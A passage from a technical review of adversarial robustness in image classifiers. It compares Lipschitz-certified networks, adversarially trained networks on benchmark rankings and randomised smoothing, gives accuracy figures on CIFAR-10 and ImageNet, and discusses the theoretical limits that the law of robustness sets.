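|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 3,072 | 19.6 | 9.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| Effective dimension of 30 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No isoperimetry | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

These values assume inputs scaled to a typical length of 1 and labels of +1 and −1. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a centred image has a length of about 14. A Lipschitz constant of 9.8 then allows a certified radius of 14/9.8, or about 1.4, which is ten times the usual 36/255. So even under the least favourable assumption about dimension, the formula does not rule out useful certificates for a network with 1.6 million parameters.

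The proven bound is weaker still. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) derives it with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512 that no one has tried to optimise. If isoperimetry is as strong as for a standard normal distribution, the proven bound for CIFAR-10 exceeds 1 only for networks with fewer than 600 parameters. The law therefore describes how robustness scales with network size, and the value it gives for any particular network is at best a rough guess.

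Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust classification of ImageNet needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call the comparison behind this estimate highly speculative. They also note that their universal law of robustness does not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise. CIFAR-10 has few wrong labels, and without noise a small, smooth and perfectly accurate classifier might exist.

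Recent work has strengthened the law of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke had to limit the size of the weights, and they constructed three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the bound. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved that two-layer ReLU networks obey the bound however large their weights are. Peter showed that the rate √(nd/p) still holds when the data have heavier tails or when successive examples depend on each other. He also cites work on random-feature models, which stay fragile at every size, so many parameters are necessary for robustness in these settings but not sufficient.

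A lower bound on L also does not describe the decision boundary, so *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) replaces L with the average distance from an input to the boundary. Its result is for a finite family of classifiers, where p is the logarithm of the family's size and is at least n. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest true error in the family, and d is large, the average distance from an input to that classifier's boundary is at most of order √(p/(nd)). Keeping this distance fixed again requires p of order nd. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, test accuracy and a measure of this distance both increased with network width.

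### How much of the loss on CIFAR-10 is unavoidable

Béthune and colleagues try to reconcile the two positions. They propose that robustness can rise up to some limit for a given training accuracy, and that exceeding this limit requires a lower training accuracy. The example with 80% positives fits this pattern, since robust accuracy cannot exceed 79.2% at the maximum clean accuracy of 88.8%, and raising it to 81.4% requires clean accuracy to fall by 2.5 points.

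On the CIFAR-10 training set, this limit is far above the radius of the attacks in use. A classifier need not lose any training accuracy up to a radius of 27/255, and at 8/255 the adversarially trained network came close to being both accurate and robust on the training images. Neither conflicts between training images nor a shortage of parameters can therefore explain much of the accuracy loss at 8/255. Béthune and colleagues add that the trade-off "lives in the shade of generalization", and on CIFAR-10 most of it does arise in generalising from the training images to new ones.

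For new images, the best evidence comes from networks trained on more data. The DyART network trained with synthetic images came within two points of the clean accuracy of undefended networks and kept 64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, so most of the usual 10-point loss in clean accuracy is avoidable. Nobody knows how much more data could narrow the remaining 30-point gap between clean and robust accuracy. Testing a finite set of images cannot answer this, because a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would look as well separated as the real images do.

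## What the two routes achieve on image benchmarks

LipNeXt, the 1-Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues, classifies 81.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly with a certified Euclidean radius of at least 36/255. The best adversarially trained network in the standard public ranking classifies 73.7% correctly under an attack that can change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The first figure is a proven minimum, while the second is a maximum that a stronger attack within the same pixel limit could lower. The perturbations allowed in the second test can also be 12 times as large in Euclidean norm.

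### Certified accuracy of Lipschitz networks

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, by Lai and colleagues, and with AOL, a network of almost orthogonal layers that Prach and Lampert published in 2022. It gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified accuracy at three Euclidean radii. Accuracies are percentages, and radii are in units of 1/255. The last three networks were also trained on synthetic images generated by a diffusion model.

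| | Parameters | Clean | 36 | 72 | 108 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, generated images | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 256 million | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
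| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At about the same size, BRONet and LipNeXt have the same clean accuracy, and LipNeXt's lead in certified accuracy grows from 0.6 points at 36/255 to 3.4 at 108/255. Hu and colleagues give no error bars, so the smallest differences could be noise. The progress since 2021 is much clearer. A network from that year whose convolutions use the Cayley map had 74.6% clean accuracy and 61.4% certified accuracy at 36/255. The LipNeXt with 256 million parameters improves on these by 10 and 12 points, without extra training images. Earlier Lipschitz networks therefore lost much of their accuracy because of their design and size, not because of the limit on the slope.

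Data sets with more classes are harder for these networks:

| | Clean | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: BRONet | 54.3 | 40.2 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, generated images | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet: BRONet | 41.2 | 29.0 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet: BRONet, 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet, 86 million, generated images | 52.3 | 40.7 |
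| LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 |

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues report a 3-point lead in certified accuracy for LipNeXt, but they compare networks trained without generated images. With generated images, BRONet comes within half a point of LipNeXt with 23 times fewer parameters. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of about 76.5%, so certification on ImageNet still lowers accuracy by roughly 20 points. The certified radius, 36/255, is also tiny for images of this size. A change that large, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each value by less than a tenth of a brightness level.

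For a radius of 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network, which reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. LiResNet, an earlier network with 51 million parameters, reached 18.8% clean and 14.2% certified accuracy.

Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt uses reduced-precision arithmetic to save computation, so its Lipschitz bound depends on rounding throughout training as well as during certification. This reservation applies to all the LipNeXt figures.

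### What size adds

Earlier Lipschitz networks gained little from extra parameters. On Tiny-ImageNet, a network from 2023 with 1.1 billion parameters certified 23.2% of images at a radius of 36/255, while a LipNeXt with 64 million certified 32.0%. LipNeXt does improve with size. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues quadrupled the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt, which multiplies the number of parameters by about 16. Clean accuracy rose from 40.5% to 51.7%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%.

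Increasing depth helped less. Going from 8 to 32 layers at a fixed width raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but going to 128 layers raised it only to 26.8%.

On the full ImageNet, doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 1. Bubeck and Sellke speculatively estimated that robust classification of ImageNet needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. If every further doubling also added 1.3 points, a network with 100 billion parameters would reach about 30% certified accuracy at that radius.

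When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further on the small data sets without adding images, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. They attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. The CIFAR-10 results already show signs of this. Going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 by 2.6 points. With generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raised all four figures, although clean accuracy gained 4.5 points and certified accuracy at 108/255 only 0.9.

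### Accuracy under attack after adversarial training

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences. They test each network with AutoAttack and also accept results from stronger attacks that others design for a particular network. For each setting, the table shows the most robust network in their downloadable collection, with accuracies in per cent.

| | Attack size | Clean | Under attack |
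|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 0.5 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 75.2 | 42.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.6 | 59.7 |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report the first result in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a large convolutional network with the TRADES loss, mostly on generated images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first on CIFAR-10, and Brau and colleagues called it the state of the art in October 2026.

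Methods that directly try to increase the distance to the decision boundary rank lower. Max-margin training comes last among the defended networks on CIFAR-10 for both kinds of attack, with 41.4% at 8/255 and 66.1% at a Euclidean length of 0.5. It used a smaller network than most of its rivals and no generated images. DyART used generated images and reached 63.9% at 8/255, but a network of the same architecture trained with TRADES reached 67.3%. The two may have used different numbers of generated images, so the choice of loss function may not explain the gap.

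Making a network robust probably lowers its clean accuracy by several points. The undefended network in the CIFAR-10 ranking scores 94.8%, only a point more than Bartoldson and colleagues' network, but it was trained without the hundreds of millions of generated images that theirs used. The best undefended networks score close to 100%.

Some of that lost clean accuracy can be recovered without any new robust training. MixedNUTS, an entry in the CIFAR-100 ranking, combines the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. Its accuracy is 83.1% on clean images, 8 points higher than that of the most robust single network, and 41.8% under attack, less than one point lower.

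### A possible ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted the test loss with the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. More realistic generated images lower both B and E. Even with a perfect image generator, the fit predicts that accuracy under the 8/255 attack levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their record network used.

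To find out what the ceiling means, three of the researchers tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that their network got wrong. Their average accuracy was about 64%, 25 percentage points lower than on the same images before the attack. If people label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set is 90.5%. The researchers judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer showed the labelled class, and that 39% of those clearly showed a different one.

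Three members of the research team are a small sample, and the close match with the fitted ceiling may be a coincidence. But the images are good evidence that an 8/255 attack can change what a picture shows. Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 classes are far apart does not contradict this. Their classifier keeps the original label for every image within 27/255 of a training image, even if the altered image looks like something else to a person. A classifier that matched human judgement would therefore score below 100% on this benchmark through no fault of its own.

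### More data improves both columns

Training with generated images raised BRONet's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.6 points and its certified accuracy by 7.7 points at 36/255 and 12 points at 108/255. The choice of Lipschitz layer made far less difference. When trained with generated images, networks with seven different kinds of layer all had clean accuracy between 85.4% and 87.2% and certified accuracy at 36/255 between 76.4% and 78.3%.

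According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found in *Intriguing properties of robust classification* (2025) that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. If this rule holds at a radius of 36/255, the generated images improved BRONet's certified accuracy about as much as tripling the real training set would have. The rule also means that each further gain requires more additional data, since ten more points require four times as much data and twenty require sixteen times as much.

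Adversarial training also benefits from extra images. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), Gowal and colleagues trained one architecture with and without them. The extra images raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 91.1% and accuracy under the 8/255 attack from 57.1% to 65.9%.

A larger training set also changes the best network size. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous record network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. With the same computation, a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images, reached 71.6% robust accuracy, against 70.7% for the larger network, with nearly the same clean accuracy.

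### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. It also produces a Lipschitz function, but by averaging over noise instead of constraining layers. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most common labels have shares p and q, the certified radius is (σ/2)·(Ψ⁻¹(p) − Ψ⁻¹(q)), where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) counts smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading methods for Euclidean certificates. Smoothing works with any classifier, but Hu and colleagues describe two drawbacks. The shares are estimates, so a small fraction of the certificates may be false, usually kept below 0.1%. Each certificate also takes thousands to tens of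 thousands of runs of the network, so most tests cover at most 1,000 images. With 1,000 images, a certified accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Large radii need especially many runs. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the largest radius that can be certified with 99.9% confidence is about 2.5σ, and using 100,000 copies raises this only to 3.8σ.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

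A change of 8/255 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of

√3,072 · 8/255 ≈ 1.74,

while the usual radius for certificates is 36/255, or about 0.14. In the other direction, a Euclidean certificate of 0.14 guarantees safety against a change of every value only up to 0.65/255, less than one brightness level. Even a certificate of 108/255 covers only 1.9/255. The certified accuracies of LipNeXt therefore provide no guarantee against the 8/255 attack.

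Each kind of attack can make changes that the other cannot. For example, a Euclidean budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change a single value by 36/255, which the per-value limit of 8/255 forbids.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) avoids the mismatch by reporting clean, certified and AutoAttack accuracy under the same limit on the change to each pixel value. However, training for proofs at 8/255 greatly reduces clean accuracy. The network trained with interval bound propagation certified 35.3% of images at that size, but its clean accuracy was 45 points below that of Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

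### Comparing whole curves

Béthune and colleagues prefer to compare whole curves of accuracy against robustness rather than rank single networks, and AOL shows why. It certifies 49.0% of CIFAR-10 images at 108/255, more than any LipNeXt trained without generated images, but its clean accuracy is about 10 points lower than the smaller LipNeXt's. AOL's layers may be better at large radii, or it may just have been trained for a larger radius. Retraining LipNeXt for a larger radius would settle the question. The training radius can greatly affect a single design's clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues' two-billion-parameter ImageNet network has 57.0% clean accuracy when trained for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1.

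The best direct comparison of the two routes comes from Chiron and colleagues, who adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested both it and their Lipschitz networks with AutoAttack at a Euclidean length of 0.5. The ResNet-18 had 87.0% accuracy on clean images and 61.9% under attack. The Lipschitz network with L = 32 had almost the same clean accuracy but was 20 points less accurate under attack. The most robust Lipschitz network, LiST with an offset of 3, was 9 points less accurate than the ResNet-18 under attack and 10 points less accurate on clean images.

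One adversarially trained network is enough to draw a conclusion, because it is more robust than every Lipschitz network in the comparison and more accurate than all but the least constrained one (L = 128), which is only about half as robust. A better attack could narrow its lead over the most robust Lipschitz network, but closing the gap would require fooling the adversarially trained network on another 9% of the images. The gap probably arises because training with current Lipschitz layers and losses does not find functions that are as good. The Lipschitz bound itself does not force the gap, since the signed distance function of any classifier satisfies it.

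The strongest networks of each kind are closer in accuracy at small radii. Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network from 2023, which has 95.5% clean accuracy in the RobustBench table, keeps 85.0% under attacks of Euclidean length 0.5. Its accuracy under attacks of length 36/255 (0.14) should therefore be between 85.0% and 95.5%, while the largest LipNeXt has a proven accuracy of 81.7% at that radius. At 108/255 (0.42), LipNeXt's proven accuracy drops to 55.8%, at least 29 points below what Wang and colleagues' network should keep. LipNeXt's true robust accuracy at that radius could be anywhere from 55.8% to its clean accuracy of 92.7%. Attacking it would narrow the range, but Hu and colleagues report only proven accuracy.
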